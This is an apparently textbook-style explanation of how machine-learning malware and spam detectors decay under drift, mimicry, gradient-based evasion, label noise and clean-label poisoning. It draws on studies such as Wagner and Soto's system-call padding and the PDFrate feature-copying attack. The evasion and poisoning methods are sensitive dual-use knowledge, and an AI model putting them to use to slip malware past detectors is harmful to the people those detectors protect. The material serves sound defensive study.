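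Recent tests try to control for several of these problems together. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency* (2026) orders Windows files by the week they were first submitted to VirusTotal and removes exact duplicates shared by the training and test sets. It also tests one random split of the same files to measure how much shuffling inflates the results. Half of the files in the test set are malware, so it repeats the evaluation at more realistic ratios, including about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. If a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, about 99% of its alerts are correct when half the files are malware, but only about 63% are correct at 1 to 55.

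### Android malware from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* examines whether old detectors are also easier to evade. It uses KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps dated from 2008 to 2020. One part comes from apps run on real devices (41,382 malicious and 36,755 harmless), and the other from apps run on an emulator (28,745 malicious and 35,246 harmless). The static features record which of 166 permissions and intents (a kind of message between apps) an app declares. The dynamic features count how often the app makes each of 288 system calls, which are requests to the operating system.

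The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on apps from one year and tested them on later years without updating them. In a separate set of runs, they retrained on all the data up to a given year before testing. They also tested on unseen apps from the training year, as a baseline. For the attack, they trained a simple surrogate on the same data, took one gradient step against it, and gave the altered feature lists to the real classifiers. After the altered values were rounded to valid ones, the attack changed four or five features per app on average. (A second attack did almost nothing, because the rounding removed nearly all of its changes.)

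| Apps and features | Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Fall in accuracy under attack from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 |
| Emulator, static | All earlier data | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.6 |
| Real device, static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| Real device, static | All earlier data | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 18.0 |
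| Emulator, dynamic | All earlier data | 60.5% | 57.2% | 22.7 |
| Real device, dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| Real device, dynamic | All earlier data | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |

Accuracy fell as the gap between training and test years grew, and models trained on apps from 2008 to 2011 lost the most. Accuracy under attack also fell, and its loss relative to the baseline grew with the gap. The rank correlation between the gap and this loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the dataset and features (a correlation of 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a bigger loss).

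This does not show that old models are generally easier to evade, because a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary apps also has lower accuracy under attack. For the dynamic features, the attack lowered accuracy by only about one point, partly because it could change each count by at most one, so ordinary decay must explain nearly all of the loss. The static features are a better test because the attack did a lot of damage there. The study also compares how often the attack flips a correct verdict in later years with how often it does so in the baseline year. For static features and models without updates, the median ratio of later years to baseline was 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on real devices, so the attack typically worked about as well against an old model as against a fresh one. The ratio increased more for some models trained on the earliest years.

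The study suggests that those increases may occur because drift moves malware closer to the classifier's boundary, so a smaller change is enough to cross it. For example, "urgent prize transfer" needs three extra words to get past the six-word filter, but "You have won a prize" needs only "regards". If spam shifted from the first kind of wording to the second for reasons unrelated to evasion, the filter would still flag it, but evading the filter would take less work.

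Retraining on all earlier data helped only with static features. With dynamic features, it lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points compared with training on a single year. The study suggests that old samples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps. That can be only part of the reason, because training on just the three most recent years also did worse than training on one (63.4% against 74.3% on the emulator). Retraining did not clearly make the models harder to attack, either. With static features, the attack flipped 25.6% of correct verdicts on the emulator after retraining and 22.2% without it, and the real-device rate was also higher after retraining.

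The attack changed lists of features without producing a working app, so these figures measure evasion in feature space. The study treats its results as associations, not as proof that drift causes vulnerability.

### Malware that hardly drifted

Singh and colleagues expected to see malware change over time and mostly did not. An antivirus company gave them more than 3,500 samples from three families of Windows malware, called Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient, with dates spread over more than five years. The samples were already unpacked. Singh and colleagues put each family in order by the creation date recorded in the files, picked an early sample at random and measured how similar every later sample was to it. Their measure was cosine similarity:

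cos(*A*, *B*) = *A*·*B* / (|*A*| |*B*|)

*A* and *B* are the feature lists of two programs. The similarity is 1 if the features occur in the same proportions and 0 if the programs have no features in common. Steady drift should make the similarity fall over time. Singh and colleagues tested this on versions of the malware Agobot that other researchers had built by switching on one function after another. The similarity fell with each version.

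They tried two kinds of feature on the three families, pairs of neighbouring bytes and pairs of neighbouring instructions, such as a "move" followed by an "add", without the data that the instructions operate on. With byte pairs, the similarity in the Agent family jumped between about 0.73 and 0.98, while the other two stayed level. With instruction pairs, each family split into a few groups at different levels of similarity, but the groups persisted throughout and did not drift.

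Retraining made little difference either. Singh and colleagues trained four classifiers on older samples and again on newer ones, using instruction pairs. Three of them separated malware from harmless files with at least 98.6% accuracy whichever set they were trained on, and their accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The fourth, a nearest-neighbour method, was less accurate with the newer training data, falling from 70.8% to 44.9%.

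The evidence is thinner than the number of years suggests. About 87% of the Agent samples date from 2008, and 1,548 of them share three timestamps from the last eleven days of that year. Singh and colleagues think the samples sharing each timestamp were probably one program packed many times. The harmless files were all Windows XP system libraries, which may be easier to tell from malware than the programs people download. The study also followed known families, so it could not detect the arrival of new ones. Singh and colleagues say their result does not show that drift is negligible in most malware.

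Their explanation is plausible. In these families, the protective layer and the malicious code seem to have evolved separately, and most of the effort to evade detection went into the packing. A detector that works on packed files therefore has to handle new byte patterns all the time, while the unpacked instructions stay much the same for years.

### Drift depends on the features

The amount of drift therefore depends partly on the features. In the formal definition, *x* is whatever the detector measures, so the same malware can drift by different amounts for two detectors. Singh and colleagues propose favoring the type of feature that drifts least. Stability alone is not enough, since a feature that has the same value in every program never drifts but is useless for detection. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier paper, describes the opposite problem, where a feature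 can work very well against the families that dominate the training data and become redundant when new ones emerge.

A detector's feature extractor, which converts inputs into numbers, can also go out of date. *Fast & Furious* (2022), by Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, tested classifiers that kept learning on nine years of Android apps. When an automatic test signalled drift, some versions updated only the classifier, while others also rebuilt the extractor that processed the apps' text. Rebuilding it led to fewer drift signals and fewer errors. An extractor fitted to old apps may have no useful way to represent a new term, and updating the classifier's weights cannot recover the missing information.

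### Telling adversarial drift from ordinary change

Defenders can check field data for some of the marks of adversarial drift that Sethi and Kantardzic propose. With correct labels, they can track harmful and harmless inputs separately to see which changed over time, and measure whether performance fell. The Android data probably fail the first check, since harmless apps changed too.

Showing that drift depends on the deployed model is much harder. The 2026 study trained its classifiers years after the apps came out, so no malware author can have been responding to them. The same holds for the classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on malware from 2009 and earlier. Malware authors may well have been responding to commercial scanners that measured similar things, but the datasets do not record which scanners they faced or what they tested against those scanners. The decay in such studies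 is real, but how much of it is adversarial is unknown.

A company that runs its own filter could better test whether spammers are responding to it by giving two groups of users filters with different weights. If "invoice" became common only in spam sent to the group whose filter counts the word as a sign of honest mail, spammers would almost certainly be responding to the filter. With a single filter, the same increase could mean that fake invoices had become a popular scam.

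## How does imitating harmless inputs defeat a detector?

The message "Urgent prize transfer. Invoice to follow after our meeting. Regards" gets past the six-word filter, but it is unusual because few legitimate emails contain all six words. A defender who noticed this could train a new filter on combinations of words and catch the next such message. Mimicry is evasion that makes a harmful input resemble harmless ones in the features the detector uses. It is harder to counter by retraining because those features give a new detector less information to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

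### Copying a program's normal behaviour

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies systems that monitor the programs on a single computer. One such system, designed by Forrest and colleagues, records every sequence of six consecutive system calls that a program makes while nobody is attacking it. Later, it counts the sequences that are not in that record. A hijacked mail program might write to a file, start listening for network connections and launch another process, which would produce several new sequences.

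Wagner and Soto assumed the attacker knows how the detector works and can approximate its store by examining similar computers. They also assumed the attacker can take over the program unnoticed, because many break-ins make no system calls until the damage begins. The attacker then needs a sequence of calls that does the damage and contains only runs already in the detector's store.

Suppose the detector stored runs of two calls instead of six, and had recorded the program making the calls "read, open, read" and, separately, "open, close, write". An attacker who needs a read followed by a write would cause an alarm, because the pair "read, write" is not in the store. But the attacker can open and close an irrelevant file in between. The sequence is then "read, open, close, write", and all three of its pairs are in the store, although the program never made this sequence.

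Wagner and Soto call such padding "no-ops" and argue that nearly every system call can serve as one. They add that the attacker can wait until the harmful calls would look normal, or steer the program towards such a moment. Most detectors also ignored the arguments of a call, so opening the password file looked the same as opening a program library. Wagner and Soto tested their ideas on pH, a detector of this type whose source code they could obtain, and modified an existing attack script so that it worked undetected.

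*Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* objects that such results apply only to short sequences of system calls and may not hold for a better choice of features. The paper also found many sequences in its attack data that never occur in normal data, and an attacker would have to hide all of them in those attacks. However, Wagner and Soto's script hid everything that pH measured.

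Defenders responded by making some detectors also check where in the program each call came from and which functions were active at the time. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues then developed an automated attack on these detectors in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*. *Extended Abstract* (2018), a paper on modelling program behaviour, instead tracked the branches the computer takes after each call. In its example, a real request to open a file and a padding request shared their first 27 branches, but the real one then went through 364 more, while the padding went through 159 that dealt with an error. This difference exposes this kind of padding, though according to the paper an attacker could in theory imitate the branches as well.

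### Blending into network traffic

Fogla and colleagues applied the idea to network traffic in 2006 and called the result polymorphic blending attacks. Polymorphism means producing many versions of a program that look different but do the same thing. Looking different from earlier attacks does not help against a detector that compares packets with normal traffic, so a blending attack also gives its packets the statistics of harmless ones.

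For example, a detector might measure how often each byte value occurs. Suppose one value makes up 1% of harmless traffic and the attack code needs 20 copies of it. The attacker can bring the share down to 1% by padding the packet with other values until it is 2,000 bytes long. If the network limits packets to 1,500 bytes, the attacker can get no lower than about 1.3% without changing the code or splitting it between packets.

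### Adding imitation to the objective

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, combined imitation with the gradient method. Lowering the score alone can lead an attack into parts of feature space that contain hardly any training data. The model's score there may be flat, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow, and a surrogate's score may differ greatly from the real detector's. Biggio and colleagues therefore reward the attack for moving towards harmless examples:

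minimise *ĝ*(*x*) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ

Here *ĝ* is the score from the real model or a surrogate, *x*₀ is the original input, and *d*ₘₐₓ limits the total change. The sum runs over *n* harmless examples *x*ᵢ that the attacker has collected. For each example, *k* = exp(−*d*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)/*h*) measures how close the altered input *x* is to it. The value is 1 for an exact copy and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth *h*. With *h* = 10, an example at a distance of 10 contributes 0.37 and one at a distance of 30 contributes 0.05.

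The sum estimates the density of harmless data around *x*, and the minus sign means a higher density lowers the objective, which the attack minimizes. The weight λ sets how much resemblance to harmless data matters relative to a low detector score. At λ = 0, resemblance has no effect. A larger λ makes the attack's path less direct, which can require more changes but makes the attack less likely to get stuck.

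Biggio and colleagues illustrated the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell 3 from 7, then altered a 3 until the classifier called it a 7. Even without imitation (λ = 0), the attack soon fooled the classifier, but the image only weakly resembled a 7. With imitation (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

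Imitation mattered more in Biggio and colleagues' experiment on malicious PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%. Without imitation, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier. An attacker who trained a surrogate classifier on only 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge of the detector.

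Small neural networks seemed much more robust to the plain attack, which stopped after a few steps on most malicious files because the network's score was almost flat around them. With λ = 500, the density term gave the attack a direction, and it evaded the networks far more often. Imitating harmless files in this way also helped against a non-linear support vector machine when the attacker had full knowledge, but it made the attack on the linear classifier less efficient. Testing with the plain attack alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

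### The PDFrate case study

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov applied the method to PDFrate, a working online service that scored any uploaded PDF on how likely it was to be malicious. The score was the share of 1,000 decision trees that voted "malicious". PDFrate used 202 features, 135 of which its designers had described publicly, and one of its training sets was available to researchers.

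Šrndić and Laskov could change 68 of the features PDFrate used, though 33 of these could only be increased. They inserted content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers skip, so the malicious part stayed intact. Wepawet, a separate analysis service, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

Their simpler attack copied all the changeable feature values of a harmless PDF into the malicious file at once. They tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and submitted only the version that did best against a local model. The other attack used the objective of Biggio and colleagues against a surrogate model. Both attacks started from 100 malicious files already in PDFrate's training data, 97 of which had scored 100% before the attack.

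| What the attacker knew | Attack | Approximate median score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Copying a harmless file | 42% |
| Features | Gradient with density term | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | Copying a harmless file | 37% |
| Features and training data | Gradient with density term | 29% |
| Features, algorithm and training data | Copying a harmless file | 28% |

Knowing the features was most of what the attacker needed. If PDFrate had flagged only files scoring above 50%, it would have missed at least three quarters of the altered files in every case except the one in the top row of the table.

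The copies were imperfect because the features depend on one another. In one file, the target length for the author's name was 0, but the targets also included two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters, so the name came out 11 characters long.

PDFrate's designers had proposed adding artificially altered malware to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked when the defender had anticipated the exact kind of alteration the attacker used, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when the defender had prepared for a different kind.

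PDFrate was an easier target than many commercial products because it was a well-documented research system and its operators did not retrain it periodically. Anyone who knew to look for the inserted content could also have spotted it easily. Šrndić and Laskov did not expect their exact results to carry over to many similar systems.

### A limit on every detector

Mimicry can harm detectors that the attacker has never studied. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a harmful input has features *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the same for a harmless input. Any detector that uses only these features flags some set *A* of feature lists. Its detection rate is the total of *P* over *A*, and its false positive rate is the total of *Q* over *A*, so

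detection rate − false positive rate = Σ [*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)], summed over *x* in *A*

The sum is largest when *A* contains exactly those feature lists that are more common among harmful inputs. Its value is then the total variation distance between the two classes:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, summed over all *x*

(The factor of ½ is there because *P* and *Q* both add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size.) It follows that

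detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(*P*, *Q*)

The limit holds for any detector, whether it uses a signature, a linear filter or a neural network. It also holds for a detector that decides partly at random, because its rates are averages of the rates of deterministic detectors.

If a feature is present in 90% of harmful inputs and 10% of harmless ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions of that feature is ½(|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|) = 0.8. If mimicry reduces the share of harmful inputs with the feature from 90% to 30%, the distance falls to ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector that relies on this feature alone can then catch more than 21% of harmful inputs.

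This is an upper bound, and the best achievable rate can be much lower. Flagging every input with the feature would catch 30% of harmful inputs but also flag 10% of harmless ones. Flagging a random tenth of the inputs with the feature would reduce false positives to 1%, but would catch only 3% of harmful inputs. Before the mimicry, the same method would have caught 9%, when the upper bound was 81%.

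The distance also distinguishes mimicry from other kinds of evasion. An altered input may fool one model without resembling anything harmless, as with the digit that barely looked like a 7. If all harmful inputs were like that, the distance could remain at 1, and a better detector could in principle catch every one. Successful imitation reduces the distance, so the defender has to measure a new property of the inputs.

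### When retraining cannot help

At a distance of 0, the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate, so the detector does no better than flagging inputs at random. This is data nullification, which Sethi and Kantardzic credit to Kantchelian and colleagues. To recover, the defender has to find new features and collect new data.

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) explains how imitation defeats a detector using two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, that are either 0 or 1. Harmless inputs are (1, 1) and harmful ones are (0, 0). The defender accepts any input with at least one feature equal to 1, so an attacker can get in with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The defender can respond to (1, 0) by requiring *X*₂ = 1, and to (0, 1) by requiring *X*₁ = 1. But no rule can block an attacker who uses (1, 1) without also blocking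 harmless inputs, because the two are identical.

### Does a well-informed model teach the attacker?

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that a model using every informative feature lets an attacker learn which features to copy. Security researchers often recommend such models because the attacker must then copy more features. If the rule uses both *X*₁ and *X*₂, an attacker can learn by repeated probing that both matter and set both to 1. Probing a rule that uses only *X*₁ can't reveal that *X*₂ matters, so the attacker may leave *X*₂ at 0.

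The claim depends on how the attacker searches. Suppose the attacker simply guesses, with all four combinations equally likely:

| The detector accepts if | Chance that a guess gets in | Chance that an accepted guess is an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *X*₁ = 1 or *X*₂ = 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| *X*₁ = 1 and *X*₂ = 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

Multiplying the two chances gives 1/4 in every row. The strictest rule blocks everything except the exact copy, so whatever gets in is a perfect imitation, but a guesser is no more likely to guess that copy. A rule that uses both features loosely leaves a guesser with less information than a rule that uses one.

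Sethi and colleagues therefore simulated a more careful attacker, who probes the detector, trains many models on different subsets of the features, and keeps only the inputs that most of these models classify as harmless. They ran this attack against a detector that used all the features and against one that left out a random half. To measure how complete the imitation was, they gave the successful attacks to 50 classifiers, each trained on half of all the features. They took a vote of 75 to 25 or closer as a sign that the attacker had copied only some of the features. They also checked how many attacks would have got past a model trained on the half that was left out.

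| Data | Partial copies, all features used | Partial copies, half hidden | Attacks that also passed the model of the hidden half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1% | 17% | 67% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 0.2% | 7.5% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 19% | 56% | 47% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 22% | 65% | 32% |
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 16% | 52% | 32% |

The results partly support the claim. Attackers imitated harmless inputs more completely when the detector used every feature, and hiding some features left the defender with something to retrain on. But hiding features did not stop the initial evasion, as 99% of attacks got past the reduced detector on every dataset. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary data by up to 4.6 percentage points. On the artificial data and the mouse movements, a model of the hidden features would still have missed about two thirds of the attacks.

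The case for the strictest kind of detector, which accepts only inputs very close to known harmless ones, is stronger than the argument suggests. On the artificial data with ten features, only 4% of attacks got past it, compared with 99% for an ordinary classifier. The gap was much smaller for mouse movements (88% against 99%), but a defender might reasonably accept a harder recovery when as few attacks succeed as in the artificial data.

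The simulated attacker also had to learn everything from the detector's verdicts, but many real attackers can collect harmless inputs. Šrndić and Laskov found their substitute harmless PDFs through web searches and copied features from them without querying PDFrate to learn which ones mattered. The scores still fell sharply, even though a third of PDFrate's features were undisclosed. Hiding a feature's importance gives little protection if the attacker copies that feature along with the others.

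### What an attacker cannot copy

The need to keep a harmful input working also limits mimicry. Biggio and colleagues point out that a malicious PDF or network packet has to contain a working exploit. To mimic a harmless file, for example, one of the PDFrate files needed its JavaScript count lowered from 3 to 0. Removing keywords risked damaging the malicious part, so the tool could only add them, and the count stayed at 3.

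If every working attack must have a particular feature, and a share *q* of harmless inputs also have it, the total variation distance between attacks and harmless inputs cannot fall below 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.5%, a detector that flags the feature catches every attack at a false positive rate of 0.5%, however well the attacker copies everything else. With *q* = 10%, it still catches every attack, but it also flags a tenth of harmless inputs. Such a feature is therefore most useful to a detector when it is rare among harmless inputs.

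Some imitation is possible but very laborious. Šrndić and Laskov cite a proof by Fogla and Lee that exact evasion is NP-complete for detectors based on short byte sequences, and report that approximate evasion is widely believed to be hard in practice too. *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (2015) describes an attack that evaded a detector for embedded systems because it was tailored to match normal system calls, but predicts that many attacks could not match them so precisely.

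These limits help to settle a disagreement about strict detectors. Biggio and colleagues recommend drawing the boundary tightly around harmless data, even though this produces more false positives, because it forces the attacker to imitate that data. Sethi and colleagues warn that it leads the attacker to imitate the data perfectly. A tight boundary works if the features include something that an attack cannot do without, but the warning applies if the attacker can copy every feature.

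A detector also has to directly measure the features an attack depends on. PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes without unpacking the compressed parts, so it could not find a keyword inside those parts, even if the attack needed that keyword to work.

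## Where does label noise come from, and what does it do to a detector?

A detector that retrains on recent data needs labels for that data, and some of the labels will be wrong or contradictory. Mimicry produces contradictions even when every label is right, because a malicious sample can look nearly the same to the detector as a benign one. Analysts and antivirus products also make mistakes or take weeks to reach a verdict, and some attackers plant misleading examples. The effect on the detector depends largely on whether the errors affect one class or both.

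### Contradictions without mistakes

Suppose 100 messages contain all six words that the six-word filter looks for. Sixty are honest letters about a real prize, and 40 are spam that imitates such letters. The training data then contain the same list of features 100 times, with 60 labels of "harmless" and 40 of "harmful". Any fixed rule based on these features has to treat all 100 messages alike, so it makes at least 40 errors. Collecting more examples or labelling them more carefully would not help. (Data nullification is the extreme case, in which the two classes coincide everywhere.)

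Near copies with opposite labels cause a different problem. A flexible model can separate a spam message from an honest one that differs by a single word, but it has to draw its boundary between them, so changing that word is enough to cross the boundary.

### Verdicts that change

Malware researchers often take their labels from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal, which often disagree. According to *An Analysis of Android Malware*, no two engines both flagged more than 52% of a collection of 2.47 million malicious apps. Researchers therefore usually count a file as malicious if at least *t* engines flag it. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that 50 of the 93 papers that explained their labelling used *t* = 1. Most papers also relied on a single scan.

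To find out how stable such labels are, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows files first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. At least one engine flagged about half of them that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for just over a year and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines. The engines changed their verdicts 2,571,809 times. More than two thirds of these changes came in pairs, in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Of the roughly 7,200 files that no engine flagged at first, 81% later received at least one malicious verdict.

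| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Always harmless | Always malicious | Label changed during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 49.0% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 48.6% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 53.3% | 16.4% | 30.2% |

When one engine's detection is enough to label a file malicious (*t* = 1), the label often depends on the day of the scan. Requiring a second engine removes most of this instability because a single engine can no longer decide the result, but very high thresholds make labels unstable again.

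Engine updates accounted for 67% of the changes. In another 15%, an engine with the same version and update date returned different results in two consecutive scans, and Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation.

A stable label can still be wrong. Some groups of engines gave nearly identical verdicts, so agreement between two engines may not be independent evidence. Zhu and colleagues also applied the same obfuscation tools, which make code hard to analyse, to known ransomware and to harmless programs. Some engines flagged many of the harmless ones, so labels from VirusTotal can be false positives as well as false negatives.

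Attackers can influence the first verdict too. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and modify them until no engine flags them. Anyone who labels such a sample from its first scan will record it as harmless.

### Labels that arrive late

Even a correct label may come too late to be useful. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, call the work of labelling the main obstacle to retraining, since an expert has to take the malware apart or a sandbox (an isolated test system) has to run it. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites a study that followed VirusTotal's labels for 30 days and found that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats.

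In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes (2024) studied how such delays affect malware classifiers. They divided a time-ordered set of Android apps into 250 periods, or epochs, of 500 apps each. A classifier classified the apps as they arrived, and a drift detector compared its predictions with the correct labels. When the detector signalled drift, the system trained a new classifier. Late labels therefore delayed both the drift signal and the data needed for retraining.

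Botacin and Gomes measured the damage by exposure:

exposure = Σ FN(*s*, *d*), summed over all samples *s* and epochs *d*

Exposure counts a malicious sample once for every epoch in which the system misses it, so a sample missed for ten epochs adds ten to the total. An ordinary detection rate would count it as one miss. With immediate labels, retraining when drift was detected roughly halved exposure. With the drift detector DDM, a label delay of 81 epochs raised exposure by 50%, and longer delays left users no better off than if the system had never retrained. With another drift detector, EDDM, a delay of 61 epochs had the same effect.

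*Machine Learning (In) Security* reports a much larger effect from label delay. A drift detector greatly improved detection when labels arrived immediately, but with a one-day delay, a model without drift detection did better overall. The tolerable delay evidently depends on the data and the system. Botacin and Gomes also did not set a fixed length in days for their epochs, because they could not find reliable figures on the delays antivirus companies face.

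The delays come partly from queues. Botacin and Gomes simulated a sandbox that could analyse only some of the 500 apps in each epoch. Analysing half of them had an effect similar to a delay of 51 epochs, and analysing a tenth had an effect similar to a delay of more than 100. Sending only the apps the classifier was unsure about shortened the queue but produced few new labels. When only apps classified with less than 60% confidence were sent, about five qualified per epoch, and exposure was 72% to 75% higher than with unlimited analysis.

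Until real labels arrive, a defender can use pseudo-labels, which are a model's own guesses. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes them as a response to label delay and notes that malware data tend to shift gradually. In Botacin and Gomes's simulation, a second classifier with more training data supplied the guesses. When the sandbox could analyse only ten apps per epoch and every app joined the queue, real labels took a long time to arrive, and pseudo-labels reduced exposure from 172% of the ideal level to 143%. When it could analyse all 500 apps, correct labels were already available, and pseudo-labels raised exposure from 100% to 111%.

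### Planted examples

An attacker who can choose labels may submit malware marked as harmless. Many defenders assign the labels themselves, which rules this out, but a backdoor attack can work even with correct labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker plants a pattern only in harmless files, which the defender correctly labels as harmless, and later adds the same pattern to malware. This involves no label noise, so a defender who checks every label will find no errors.

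When retraining a detector, a defender may add an attacker's altered inputs to the training set. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that many methods for finding drift look for samples that differ from the old data. Altered inputs may differ too, so the defender may mistake them for ordinary drift.

### How wrong labels move the boundary

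Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that an input with features *x* is harmful. Suppose a share *r* of harmful inputs enters the training data as harmless, and no harmless input is labelled harmful. A model that learns these labels perfectly will estimate the probability of harm as

*q*(*x*) = (1 − *r*) *p*(*x*)

The model flags an input if *q*(*x*) is above 50%, which requires

*p*(*x*) > 1/(2(1 − *r*))

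At *r* = 0.3, the model flags an input only if the true probability that it is harmful is above 71%. An input that is harmful 65% of the time is labeled harmful only 45.5% of the time, so the model accepts it. At *r* = 0.5, the threshold rises to 100% and the model flags nothing.

A defender who knew *r* could correct for it by lowering the threshold to (1 − *r*)/2, or 35% in the first case. But *r* is hard to measure, because it depends on how many harmful inputs nobody recognised. It also differs between kinds of input, because the attacks recorded as harmless tend to be those that evaded the detector.

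This can become a loop in a spam filter. Suppose the filter sets each word's weight to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. In January, "prize" occurs in 370 of 1,000 spam messages and 50 of 1,000 legitimate ones, so its weight is ln(0.37/0.05) = 2.0, as in the six-word filter.

The same mix of mail arrives in February, but spammers have added ordinary words to 150 of the messages containing "prize", and the filter accepts them. Nobody reports them, so the mail server records them as harmless. "Prize" now occurs in 220 of the 850 messages labelled as spam and in 200 of the 1,150 labelled as harmless. Retraining lowers the word's weight to ln(0.259/0.174) = 0.4.

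The message "You have won a prize" used to score 0.9. If the constant stays at −1.1, the message now scores −0.7 and the filter accepts it, although the sender changed nothing. In March it may enter the training data as another message labeled harmless and lower the weight further. If the February messages had been labeled correctly, the filter would have learned that words such as "invoice" and "regards" also occur in spam. That would have made the attack harder to repeat.

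In February, only 15% of all spam had the wrong label, but 41% of spam containing the word "prize" did. Of the 420 messages with that word, 370 (88%) were spam, but only 52% were labeled as spam. If another 11 spam messages had gone unreported, most of the messages with that word would have been labeled harmless.

The loop depends on the detector's verdict becoming the label. *Machine Learning (In) Security* warns that some systems retrain on the classifier's own predictions, which may expose them to poisoning and lower their detection rate over time. Pseudo-labels carry the same risk until the real labels replace them. User reports and sandbox results can break the loop if they cover some of the inputs the detector accepted, since a defender who investigates only alerts will never correct the label of a missed attack.

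### Errors in both directions

Symmetric noise has a different effect. If each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the true class, the apparent probability of harm is

*q*(*x*) = (1 − η) *p*(*x*) + η(1 − *p*(*x*))

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

*q*(*x*) − ½ = (1 − 2η)(*p*(*x*) − ½)

As long as η is below 50%, *q* is above one half exactly when *p* is, so the ideal boundary doesn't move but is harder to find. With η = 0.3, an input that is harmful 80% of the time is labeled harmful 62% of the time, which shrinks its distance from the boundary from 30 percentage points to 12. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a learner needs at least six times as many to determine with the same confidence which side the input belongs on.

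### Memorised errors

That calculation assumes a model that averages over the noise. Large neural networks can instead fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify new data accurately. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

Label noise may help an attacker. Suppose a filter gives each message the label of the most similar message in its training set. The set contains many copies of "urgent prize transfer", all labelled as spam, and one copy of "urgent prize transfer regards", mislabelled as harmless. The filter still flags the original message, but a spammer can get past it by adding "regards". Getting past the six-word filter took three extra words. Ordinary test data would hardly reveal the problem if few messages contained exactly those four words.

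Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define adversarial error as the probability that an input has a misclassified point within a given distance of it. The theorem assumes that *k* balls of radius ρ in feature space together contain at least a share *c*₁ of the data. Each ball must contain at least a share *c*₂/*k*, and all the data inside a ball must belong to one class. Each training label is wrong independently with probability η. If the number of training examples satisfies

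*m* ≥ (*k*/(η*c*₂)) ln(*k*/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least *c*₁ at distance 2ρ.

In the proof, each training example has a chance of at least η*c*₂/*k* of falling in a given ball and having a wrong label. With *m* examples, the chance that a particular ball contains no such point is at most δ/*k*, so the chance that any of the *k* balls lacks one is at most δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in a ball with a mislabeled point is within 2ρ of a point that the classifier gets wrong.

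The number of wrong labels can be small. If ten equally common clusters contain all the data, with η = 1% and δ = 5%, about 5,300 training examples are enough, and only about 53 of them have wrong labels. The same reasoning applies if wrong labels occur only on harmful inputs, because an attacker needs only one accepted point near each harmful cluster.

### Experiments with images

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits from MNIST. In one experiment, they made 4,000 training images by adding random variation to a single 0 and a single 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network, and attacked it with a gradient method that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. With little variation, the network could not separate the mislabelled images from the rest and failed to memorise them, and its adversarial error stayed low. With more variation, it fitted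 every label. At some noise rates, its error on ordinary test images stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply.

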